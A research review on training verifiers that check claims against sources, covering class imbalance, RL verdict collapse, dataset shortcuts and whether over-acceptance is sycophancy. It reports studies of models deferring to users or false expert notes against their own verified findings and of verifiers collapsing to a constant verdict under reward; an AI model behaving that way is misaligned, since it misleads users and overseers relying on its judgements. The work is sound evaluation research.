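Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier to write a critique of a mathematical solution and end with "true" or "false". Most of their examples were incorrect solutions, and after reinforcement learning on this uneven data, the verifier tended to output "false" for everything. They then trained a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. When a small solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, weighting them by this verifier's scores gave 58.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a simple majority vote.

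*RL Tango* (2025) trained a verifier alongside the model whose solutions it judged. That model got most problems wrong at first, so most of the early labels were "incorrect", and the verifier soon output nothing else. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a baseline without balanced sampling ended up rejecting nearly all solutions, including correct ones. The version that worked used balanced sampling but also a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balanced sampling.

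Cross-entropy and reinforcement learning reward uncertainty differently. Suppose a verifier can't tell a group of solutions apart, and 75% of them are wrong. With cross-entropy, its best output is a probability of 0.75. In reinforcement learning, it has to commit to a verdict and earns 1 if the verdict is right. If it outputs "wrong" with probability *q*, its expected reward is:

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

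This keeps rising until *q* = 1, so a label that makes up 75% of the data ends up as 100% of the verdicts. The same happens with a 55% majority, but more slowly.

It's also hard to get out of that state. Once every attempt gives the same verdict, all attempts at a given example earn the same reward, so under GRPO their advantages are all zero. *RL Tango* therefore describes the collapse as trivial but locally stable. A developer can't repair it afterwards by moving the threshold either. Yang and colleagues, for example, score each solution by the share of 16 critiques that end in "true". A verifier that always outputs "false" gives every solution a score of zero, so no threshold can separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

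*RL Tango* prevented the collapse with milder weights than full balancing would need. It weighted each solution by one over the square root of its class's size. With 900 incorrect solutions and 100 correct ones, each correct one counts three times as much as an incorrect one, and the incorrect ones still have three times the total influence. Full balancing would make each correct one count nine times as much. Apparently, the imbalance only has to shrink enough for the verifier to start learning from the evidence.

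### Whether to balance the data or match them to use

In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) give advice that seems to contradict Liu and colleagues'. Their verifier checks whether an answer to a scientific question is equivalent to a reference answer, for instance when the same formula is written in two ways. They first trained it on written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, because they worried that on uneven data it would rely on label frequencies instead of reasoning.

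The finished verifier, which has 8 billion parameters, was 86.3% accurate on the team's own benchmark, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5. But Zheng and colleagues never trained a version without the balancing, so it is unclear how much the balancing helped.

The two teams' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because each team's training ratio roughly matched its test ratio. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested on balanced data, while Liu and colleagues used RAGTruth's natural mix for both.

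The training methods also differ in how well they tolerate imbalance. A token classifier trained with cross-entropy outputs probabilities, so a developer can correct for a moderate imbalance after training, if it needs correcting at all. A verifier trained by reinforcement learning on single verdicts can collapse before it learns anything, so balancing its data is safer, at least early in training. Balancing also makes sense when the prevalence of hallucinations is unknown, provided the verifier outputs probabilities that a developer can adjust once it's known.

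Extreme ratios hurt either kind of training because the verifier sees too few examples of the rarer label to learn to recognize it. *SHAM-Bench* therefore advises developers to include enough hallucinations, especially of the rare kinds, but to preserve the mix they expect in use or model it explicitly. It doesn't treat class balancing as sufficient by itself.

A dataset can also be balanced overall but uneven within its parts. RAGTruth as a whole is close to even, but errors are so much more common in its data-to-text responses that a verifier could learn to rate any text based on a structured record as likely to contain errors. To prevent a similar shortcut, *Heimdall* (2025), another verifier of mathematical solutions, leaves out problems for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. Training on these could teach it to accept solutions to easy problems and reject solutions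 to hard ones. Zohrabi and colleagues balance image captions position by position for much the same reason.

### No experiment isolates the class ratio

No published experiment seems to vary only the class ratio in the training data of a verifier that checks answers against documents. The closest is probably by Yang and colleagues, but it concerns mathematics, and their final recipe also left out the solutions to easier questions.

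Two studies varied the ratio systematically, but they trained models that answer questions, not verifiers. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained three models to answer when the source contains enough information and to abstain when it doesn't. The share of examples that called for an answer was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. As this share rose, the models generally answered more often when they should have abstained, and abstained less often when they should have answered. Accuracy peaked near 50% for all three. This is the clearest evidence that the ratio can change a model's behaviour. It is relevant to verifiers because abstaining when the source lacks the information is fairly close to flagging a baseless claim. The peak at 50% is less informative, because the paper measures faithfulness on pairs of contexts, which probably gives the two cases equal weight.

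*RSHallu* (2026) found a much weaker effect. It trained a model to answer ordinary and misleading questions about satellite and aerial images, varying the ratio of the two while keeping the total fixed. An even split did best, although ordinary questions outnumbered misleading ones in the test. This is some evidence against matching the training data to the expected mix, but the differences were small, and the paper concludes that the ratio doesn't matter much.

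RAGTruth is large enough for the missing experiment, which would vary the share of flawed responses in the training data. Its training set has at least 1,200 clean and 1,200 flawed responses for each of the three tasks, so a team could draw sets of 4,000 responses, a third from each task, with any share of flawed responses from 10% to 90%. The team would train the same model several times on each set and count misses and false alarms separately on one fixed test set. It would also have to control for which models wrote the responses. Mistral-7B hallucinated far more often than GPT-4, so a set with more flawed responses would otherwise also contain more responses from Mistral-7B.

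The team could then apply the standard correction for prevalence to each verifier's probabilities. If the differences between the verifiers disappeared, the ratio would only have moved the point at which they flag a claim. If differences remained, the ratio would also have affected how well they learned to use the evidence, and fixing that would require better training data.

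## Whether leaning toward "supported" is sycophancy

Even if that experiment showed that a verifier trained mostly on clean responses accepts too many claims, it would not show sycophancy, which means agreeing because of who holds a view or what the asker seems to want. If the verifier has only learned that most claims are labeled "supported", a developer can often correct it by moving the threshold. That won't work for a verifier that defers to people, because it may wrongly accept or wrongly reject a claim depending on what they seem to believe or want.

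### How assistants learn to agree

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, varying only what the user said about each task. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When the user questioned its answers with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

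Sharma and colleagues traced part of this to the assistants' training, in which people compare two responses and pick the better one. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 such pairs by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts people's choices from these features:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, so an assistant that learns to please raters also learns to agree with users. But selecting responses more strongly for high scores from the model that scored responses in Claude 2's training increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

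A verifier can learn sycophancy only from data in which someone's opinion varies and agreeing with it is rewarded. The hallucination corpora described so far contain sources, questions, answers and labels, but usually don't record who hopes the answer is right. A verifier trained on data in which 90% of claims are supported can learn that "supported" is common, but it can't learn to side with a person whose opinion never appears. A corpus could teach sycophancy if, for example, some prompts named a senior lawyer as the answer's author and those answers were nearly always labeled "supported".

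Whether a verifier's over-acceptance could be sycophancy also depends on the model it was built from. LettuceDetect's encoder learned by predicting hidden words, not from human ratings, so its over-acceptance can't come from the process that Sharma and colleagues describe. A verifier built on a chat model may inherit sycophancy from that model, whatever the class ratio of its later training data.

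### Three reasons to accept the refund

A verifier might accept the claim that the supplier refunds unused fees, even though the contract never mentions such refunds, for any of three reasons. It may have learned to favor "supported" because most claims in its training data were supported, and found too little evidence against this one. It may be deferring, either to the head of the legal department, whom the prompt names as the author, or to an asker who is clearly counting on the money. Or it may trust the claim because it reads like a sentence from a contract and many software contracts do promise refunds. The verdict is the same in each case, so counting wrongly accepted claims doesn't show which cause was responsible.

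*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, a general readiness to believe statements, from sycophancy, in which a model has learned that agreeing with people's stated preferences earns rewards.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) adds the stricter condition that the model can identify the claim as false, since otherwise it may agree out of ignorance. The paper therefore uses only facts that the smallest model in the study judges correctly. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used a similar filter when training models not to follow a user's wrong opinion. The training worked best after removing claims that the model couldn't judge correctly. By this standard, a verifier that accepts a false claim about notice because it missed clause 14 isn't sycophantic. To be sycophantic, it would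 have to reject the claim when nobody has expressed an opinion, then accept it when somebody has.

Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the user may be right. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains detectors to recognise sycophancy from a model's internal signals. In 29% of its non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is correct. A detector that had only learned to spot agreement would wrongly label these examples sycophantic.

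### Who connects skewed corpora with sycophancy

No published source seems to claim outright that skewed hallucination corpora teach verifiers sycophancy. *SHAM-Bench* comes closest, attributing both over-flagging and over-acceptance to the training data, but it calls them over- and under-prediction. Over-flagging is hard to explain as sycophancy because it is unlikely to please anyone. The RL4HS verifier learned to return empty lists too often because of how its rewards were calculated.

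Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a benchmark of legal claims for *When Citations Mislead?*. They note that lawyers overwhelmingly cite cases in support of a point, so a natural corpus of citations would contain very few unsupported claims, which they worry would harm claim classification. Separately, they give language models' tendency toward sycophancy as a reason to test baseless claims. They don't connect the scarcity of unsupported claims to sycophancy, and they trained no verifier, so they couldn't have observed one cause the other.

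Other papers use "sycophancy" for over-acceptance in general. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) examines models that score how well pictures of fantasy characters match their descriptions. It uses "evaluator-specific sycophancy" to describe a model giving an unjustifiably high score for reasons with no basis in the picture, even though nobody has asked for a high score.

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* is harder to classify. It gave models self-contradictory mathematical problems, and GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of them, or 70% when problems beyond its competence were excluded. Someone who asks for a solution implies that one exists, so going along with the problem could be deference. But nearly every problem in a model's training presumably had a solution, so the model would behave the same way if it had simply learned to expect one. The paper also found that training on human feedback made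 the behaviour more common, which is some evidence for deference.

### Judges that believe too much

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 100 genuine and 100 deceptive hotel reviews and asked whether each writer was lying. They used three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the genuine reviews but only 16% of the deceptive ones. Barkett and colleagues call this pattern sycophantic.

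However, none of the prompts gave the user's opinion of a review, and the models had no source to check the reviews against. With the neutral prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 69.5% of the time and o3 67%, but GPT-4.1 and both DeepSeek models could barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones. GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that finds so little evidence should follow its prior, and most hotel reviews outside the experiment are presumably genuine.

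The table shows the share of reviews that six of the models judged truthful under each prompt.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt that raises the possibility of deception | Prompt that gives the true 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
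| o3 | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |

If a mistaken prior were the only problem, telling the models the true rate should have led each of them to believe about 50% of the reviews. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to that, but GPT-4.1 changed little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most when the prompt merely raised the possibility of deception, going from believing two thirds of the reviews to disbelieving 71% of them. Although that shift made the model less trusting, it is arguably closer to sycophancy than the truth bias is, because the wording hints at what the asker suspects.

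Even without any hint, a model can also lean toward rejecting claims. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) gave a fact-checking model misleading justifications, with the words that would reveal the verdict masked. The model followed 85.6% of those that argued against a claim and only 26.6% of those that argued for one. The paper attributes this partly to the masking, which removed more of the useful words from supportive text. It also suggests that the model had learned from pretraining that claims people bother to fact-check are usually false. In that case, the model would favour "unsupported" partly because it had learned that this label is more common.

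### Judges with evidence to check

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested verifiers that judge whether an agent completed a task on a website, on a computer or with a robot. One task was to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Models from more than 13 families tended to approve failed attempts, and some caught only half of the failures. The tendency persisted across more than 28 ways of setting up the judgement. Andrade and colleagues call it agreement bias and suggest that pretraining and human feedback may cause it, but they measured only the over-acceptance itself.

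In their remedy, the model first describes what success would look like, having seen only the task and a little initial information, such as the first screenshot. It then judges the attempt against that description. This raised the share of failures caught by up to 25 percentage points. The remedy changed neither the user nor the model's training, so the verifiers must have been giving too much credit to attempts that looked plausible. A learned prior could still contribute, because a clear standard strengthens the evidence against a failed attempt, making it more likely to overcome the prior. The bias also grew when the agent was more capable than its verifier. A capable agent's failures probably look more convincing, but they are also harder to detect.

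Demir and Canbaz's benchmark is closer to the contract, because each verifier receives a complete court decision and one claim about it. The benchmark contains 85 decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 claims, of which a quarter are supported, half are contradicted and a quarter are baseless. Seven models judged the claims without special training.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted | Baseless claims accepted |
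|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, since Demir and Canbaz also used it to build the dataset. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the baseless claims, which was far from typical, but it rejected contradicted claims about as well as the other models did. It could show this gap if it had learned that "supported" is the more common label, because missing support is weaker evidence than a contradiction and does less to overcome that expectation. Deference is a less likely explanation, since the prompt contained only brief instructions, the decision and the claim.

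Llama's accuracy also depended on the type of baseless claim. It correctly labelled 72% of claims that the court had declined to address an argument, but only 24% of claims that added a relevant precedent the decision never cites. Such precedents are familiar to a model trained on a lot of legal text, which suggests that familiarity makes Llama more likely to label a claim "supported".

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims in the benchmark that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that the models often relied on general legal knowledge. For example, one decision upholds a conviction under a section of the traffic law that it identifies only by number. The claim accurately describes the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, but Demir and Canbaz labelled it baseless because the decision doesn't use those words. A traffic lawyer could presumably infer the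 offence from the section number, though, so "supported" is a defensible verdict if entailment depends on the reader, as Korman and colleagues argued. Some of these errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as support.

### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested deference directly in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Four language models acted as judges of whether an agent had completed its task, and they could run code, query databases and open files to check. Each judge assessed an attempt three times without a note and three times with one, with everything else unchanged, and the majority decided the verdict in each set of three. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's.

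The note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on all five datasets, and up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the new rows, checked a sample of them and concluded that the copying had very probably succeeded. It still failed the attempt, writing that it deferred to the expert. A panel of models compared the judges' records and put between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts in this category. This comes close to sycophancy in the strict sense, because the judge had already worked out the right answer.

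In a related test, asserting a fault in a note moved the judge much more than asking it to check for that fault. Confident wording also strengthened the effect, as did attributing the note to an expert instead of another language model. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. But even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the attempt overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

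Deferring to an expert can be right. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an attempt succeeded, and experts are right 90% of the time. If an expert disagrees, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so the judge should change its verdict. But if the judge is 99% sure because it has counted the rows, the odds after the disagreement are still 11:1, and it should keep its verdict. The judges erred by giving too little weight to what they had verified themselves.

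The notes also led to the correction of 30% of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had originally got wrong, though only about a third of these corrections came from better investigation. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%.

The most important result for verifiers is that, on four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. The same judge can flag too much or accept too much depending on the note, so deference isn't a lean toward approval. A skewed class ratio, by contrast, pushes every verdict the same way whoever is asking.

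These results may overstate the problem for document verifiers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yield more to authorities than to users, and more on subjective tasks than on objective ones. Checking a notice period against a contract is fairly objective, and a user hoping for a particular answer has less authority than an expert reviewer.

### Biased searches and stable verdicts

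*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied a fact-checking system in which a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, and the system then retrieves real texts that resemble them. Bakke and Heggelund instructed the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, and found that the system's verdicts hardly changed.

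The instruction considerably changed which evidence the system retrieved. Only 42% of the documents retrieved under the supporting or refuting instruction came up under both. But across 500 claims, the supporting instruction raised the share of "supported" verdicts by only 4 percentage points, and neither of the other two instructions changed any label's share by more than 0.8 points.

This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, because the biased instruction went only to the search step and not to the step that gave the verdict. The experiment therefore tested how verdicts respond to different evidence rather than to someone's wishes. The small shifts are also net figures, so they would hide verdicts that changed in opposite directions. And the bias was weaker than intended, because the model refused to write some of the supporting articles for 94 of the claims, including one that 5G causes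 COVID-19.

### A test that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied both the share of supported examples in the training data and what a person seemed to want. A combined test could start with the verifiers from the RAGTruth experiment proposed above, whose training sets differ only in that share. Each verifier would judge the same claims against the same sources, with different notes in the prompt. In one version the asker expects the claim to be supported, in another the asker expects it to be unsupported, and in others the note names a senior lawyer or a trainee as the author. The test would also need prompts with no note and prompts with an irrelevant one, since any unfamiliar text might change a verifier's judgments.

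Unlike a contrastive pair, in which two nearly identical examples have different labels, this test changes only the note and keeps the correct label the same. To rule out ignorance, the team would measure deference on claims that the verifier judges correctly without a note. To test for trust in fluent text, the team would also need to reword the claim without changing its meaning.

| Change | If label frequency is the cause | If deference is the cause | If fluent text is the cause |
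|---|---|---|---|
| Asker expects "supported" | No effect | More claims accepted | No effect |
| Asker expects "unsupported" | No effect | More claims flagged | No effect |
| More supported examples in training | More claims accepted, with or without a note | No effect | No effect |
| Clumsier wording, same meaning | No effect | No effect | Fewer claims accepted |

All three causes could operate at once. In the simplest case, their effects add up in log-odds:

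log-odds of "unsupported" = evidence + training ratio + note + wording

If skewed corpora teach sycophancy, the note should have a larger effect on a verifier trained on skewed data. This prediction is more specific than any in the table.

The team would have to measure that effect in log-odds, because counting changed verdicts could mislead them. Suppose a verifier trained on balanced data gives the refund claim a probability of 0.80 of being unsupported, which is log-odds of 1.4. A hopeful note from the asker lowers the log-odds by 1.0, leaving a probability of 0.60, so the verifier still flags the claim. Training on 75% supported claims lowers the starting log-odds by 1.1, to a probability of 0.57. The same note now lowers the probability to 0.33, and the verifier accepts the claim. The note lowers the log-odds by 1.0 in both cases, so the skewed training didn't make the verifier more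 deferential. The verdict changes only in the second case because that training had already moved the verifier closer to its threshold.

One more training set would show whether the test can detect learned deference. It would have equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, with notes that agree with the label 90% of the time. If a verifier trained on it followed false notes more often than one trained on the same claims with random notes, it would have learned to defer even though the labels were balanced.

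## Balanced and deliberately altered datasets

Altered examples let developers choose the class ratio of their training data without paying people to read long documents to find errors. But edits can leave traces in the text, and a verifier may learn to recognise them instead of checking claims against the source.

### Editing the claim or the source

The table shows the usual edits applied to the contract. The example of a dropped qualifier uses the version in which a schedule extends the notice period to 90 days during the first year.

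| Edit | Before | After | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a number | Either party may leave on 30 days' notice | Either party may leave on 60 days' notice | contradicted |
| Swap an entity | Notice takes effect when the other side receives it | Notice takes effect when the court receives it | contradicted |
| Negate | The notice must be in writing | The notice need not be in writing | contradicted |
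| Add a plausible detail | The notice must be in writing | The notice must be in writing and go by registered post | baseless |
| Drop a qualifier | After the first year, either party may leave on 30 days' notice | Either party may leave on 30 days' notice | contradicted |
| Edit the source | The contract includes clause 14 | The contract lacks clause 14 | baseless |

Editing a source or a claim doesn't always change whether the source supports the claim. Deleting the contract clause that sets a notice period, for example, leaves a claim about that period supported if a summary of terms on page 1 repeats it. Similarly, if a contract never mentions refunds, it doesn't support the claim that the supplier refunds unused fees, and negating the claim leaves it unsupported. Such failures are harder to rule out in longer sources.

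An edit and its original form a contrastive pair. One kind of pair keeps the contract fixed and changes the claim, so "30 days" is supported and "60 days" is contradicted. The other kind keeps the claim at "30 days" and changes clause 14 from 30 days to 60. A developer can also combine the two:

| | Clause 14 gives 30 days | Clause 14 gives 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claim says 30 days | supported | contradicted |
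| Claim says 60 days | contradicted | supported |

Here each claim appears once with each label, and so does each version of the contract. A verifier that reads only the claim or only the contract therefore can't do better than chance.

### From fixed rules to language models

FactCC, which Kryściński, McCann and colleagues published in 2020, made its training data with simple rules. For unsupported examples, a program took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or negated the sentence. For supported examples, it used the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. This took little work, but it produced only the kinds of errors the rules covered.

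Text written to fit a label can contain clues to that label. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI, a large entailment dataset, but gave it only the claims, without the source text. It still chose the right label out of three for about 67% of claims. Crowd workers had written each claim to fit a given label, and their habits, such as using "nobody" in contradictions, helped reveal it. Having nearly equal numbers of each label in SNLI didn't prevent this.

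VitaminC (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used edits to the source instead. When a Wikipedia editor updates a figure, a claim that the old version supported may conflict with the new one. The dataset draws on more than 100,000 such revisions and pairs the same claim with both versions, which are otherwise nearly identical.

MiniCheck applies a similar idea, using a language model to create its training data. In one of its two methods, the model writes two sentences that support a fact only when combined, then writes a document around them. Leaving out one of the sentences produces a second document that doesn't support the fact. The verifier is therefore trained on the same claim with both labels and has to combine two pieces of evidence, which the maximum rule can't do.

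### Rewriting real answers

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite a chatbot's answers twice, once to make them faithful to the source and once to add a hallucination. They didn't tell it what kinds of hallucination to add. Each rewrite cost less than a cent, compared with 20 cents for one human annotation.

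They trained the same small model, T5-base, on their own data and on two older datasets, FADE and HaluEval. FADE was built by changing entities in human-written replies, and HaluEval by using a language model to add predefined types of errors. The table gives each trained model's macro F1 on the chatbot's unedited answers and the share of hallucinations in each dataset that introduce a new entity.

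| Training data | Macro F1 | Hallucinations that add a new entity |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 0.625 | 67.5% |
| HaluEval | 0.702 | 37% |
| Rewritten answers | 0.762 | 16% |
| (The chatbot's own errors) | – | 5% |

The verifier did better the more closely the artificial errors resembled the chatbot's own. In over half of its hallucinations, the chatbot attached an unsupported attribute to something the source did mention. But a match in style may explain some of the gain, because GPT-4 wrote both the test answers and the rewrites, while the older datasets used human-written replies as their supported examples.

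The labels were much less reliable than the scores suggest. When people checked the rewrites of 100 answers, only 51% of those labelled faithful actually were, compared with 41% of the original answers. Of the deliberate hallucinations, 5% were faithful. A training set with equal numbers of each kind would therefore be about 28% faithful rather than 50%.

Even so, the faithful rewrites were useful. Macro F1 fell to 0.683 when Zhang and colleagues used the chatbot's original answers as the supported examples instead, possibly because more of those answers were mislabelled. Or, with only one class rewritten, the verifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style, which is a less useful clue when GPT-4 rewrites both classes.

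### Inserting errors into texts about long documents

Liu, Halder and colleagues, whose verifier encodes a document in chunks, gave each of their 7,457 book-chapter summaries a 50% chance of being altered. To create a baseless error, they told GPT-4o to add a sentence of made-up information on the topic. To create a contradiction, they told it to rewrite one sentence so that it "utterly contradicts" the original.

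They considered reading every chapter too expensive, so nobody checked the labels by hand. Instead they measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and P(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to each one. The average fell slightly after the edits, from 18.52 to 18.26, which Liu, Halder and colleagues take as a sign of quality. But the calculation doesn't use the chapter, so it can't show whether an inserted sentence is unsupported. The drop could also point to a flaw in the dataset. Human experts wrote all the supported summaries, while each altered one contains a sentence by GPT-4o, and machine-written sentences tend to be more predictable. A verifier could therefore identify the altered summaries by looking for that sentence, without checking the chapter.

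Some evidence suggests that this shortcut isn't easy to find. Two other long-document encoders trained on the same summaries had precisions of about 48%, below the 52% from flagging everything. The successful verifier may still have found the shortcut, and a run with the chapters hidden would show whether it did.

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested whether artificial examples with long sources make better verifiers. The sources were medical papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories. GPT-4o summarised each document, wrote supported claims from the summary, and then changed some to add unsupported facts or contradict the source. Annotators agreed with at least 97% of the labels in a sample of 540 claims, though only for sources of up to 4,000 tokens.

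They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 4,000 claims, half of them supported. They used three test sets, one of which they built with the same procedure as the training data. The second, UniSummEval, contains sentences from model-written summaries, 92% of them supported. The third, FinDVer, contains claims about financial reports, which are on average eight to ten times as long as the sources in the other two sets. The table gives F1 scores.

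| Model and training | Artificial claims | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, short human-written examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, long artificial examples | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no extra training | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, long artificial examples | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |
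| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The artificial data helped Llama on the financial reports, but short human-written examples gave it most of the same gain. Qwen, which started stronger, got worse on two of the three sets. On UniSummEval, the set closest to natural errors, neither model changed by more than 0.03 in these comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.97 on the artificial claims, but this isn't a good guide to its ability because it wrote them.

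Longer training sources also gave better results, at least up to the 16,000 tokens tested. Training on a mixture of contradicted and baseless claims gave better results than training on baseless claims alone in five of six comparisons, raising Llama's average on FinDVer from 0.52 to 0.56. So a dataset with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims can still be unbalanced in its kinds of error.

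### Why balance doesn't remove the traces

Suppose an editing procedure lengthens many answers, so that 60% of altered answers exceed 50 words but only 10% of unaltered ones do. In a balanced set of 1,000 answers, 300 altered answers and 50 unaltered ones are long. A verifier that flags every long answer catches those 300 and correctly passes 450 short, unaltered ones, so it is right 75% of the time without reading the sources.

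Balancing changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule but leaves the trace's likelihood ratio at 6 to 1. It can even make the shortcut more useful. With 900 unaltered answers and 100 altered ones, 90 of the 150 long answers would be unaltered, so length alone wouldn't justify flagging an answer. In the balanced set, 86% of long answers are altered, so length alone would be enough.

Long sources probably make this worse. Finding clause 14 is much harder in thirty pages than on one, but an odd phrase in the answer is equally easy to spot in both cases. Because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, a verifier that checks long sources poorly is more likely to learn to rely on the answer.

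PHANTOM, the benchmark of financial filings, has this kind of trace, since its hallucinated answers tend to be longer. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura measured how well a detector can perform on that benchmark from the answer alone. They used probes, which are small classifiers applied to the internal signals of a language model as it processes a text. The model received the question, source and answer in one condition, only the question and answer in another, and only the answer in a third.

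With everything available, the probe scored 0.97 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. On this measure, an uninformed detector scores the share of unsupported answers, and the answer alone provided 80.6% of the probe's gain over that baseline. If half of the answers were unsupported, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer-only score would be:

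0.50 + 0.806 × (0.97 − 0.50) ≈ 0.88

For a harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote false answers after seeing the question, source and correct answer. On this set, using the answer alone to detect false answers worked nearly as well as using everything together. Using the answer alone worked much less well on TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people.

Two controls test whether a fault in the experiment could explain these scores. One shuffles the labels, which should reduce the scores to chance if the experiment is sound. The other replaces each answer with a hash, a meaningless code computed from it, to check whether the signal comes from the answer's words. Magata and Shimomura conclude from the controls that it does.

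The audit tested probes on a model's internal signals, and a verifier that reads text may behave differently. A high answer-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a detector with access to the source may not use it. One could test whether a given verifier does by keeping the answer fixed, changing the relevant clause in the source, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested six datasets for similar problems. It scored answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, without using a model's internal signals. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one. The wording score reached 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.50, which is chance, on RAGTruth and one other set of freely generated answers.

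This evidence is weaker than it looks because the wording score relies on the reference answer, so it doesn't show that an answer's label can be guessed from its style alone. The comparison does show how much easier the constructed datasets can be. On RAGTruth, none of the study's 22 methods, most of them based on internal signals, did significantly better than chance, although verifiers that read the text, such as LettuceDetect, do far better there.

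A developer can check with little effort whether a detector relies on shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing the detector with naive classifiers that use only simple features of the training data, and testing whether the detector handles logical operations such as negation.

### Making the same words appear with both labels

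The most direct remedy is to break the link between the trace and the label. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) did this in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* by inserting "not" into both true and false claims, which made some true claims false and some false claims true. GPT-4o made the changes, three further runs of GPT-4o checked them, and the researchers inspected the 1,950 pairs they kept from a set of 6,257.

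The inserted word lowered the accuracy of models that had no special training on such pairs. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on answers to questions and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue. Seo and colleagues found that models tended to label the negated claims as hallucinations. Training on a dataset where negation is used only to make false claims will presumably strengthen that tendency.

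Handling every trace this way would require identifying them all. Editing the source handles all the traces in the claim at once. If the refund claim appears once with a contract that promises refunds and once with a contract that doesn't, every feature of the claim, including its length and style, occurs equally often with each label, so a verifier that reads only the claim will be right exactly half of the time.

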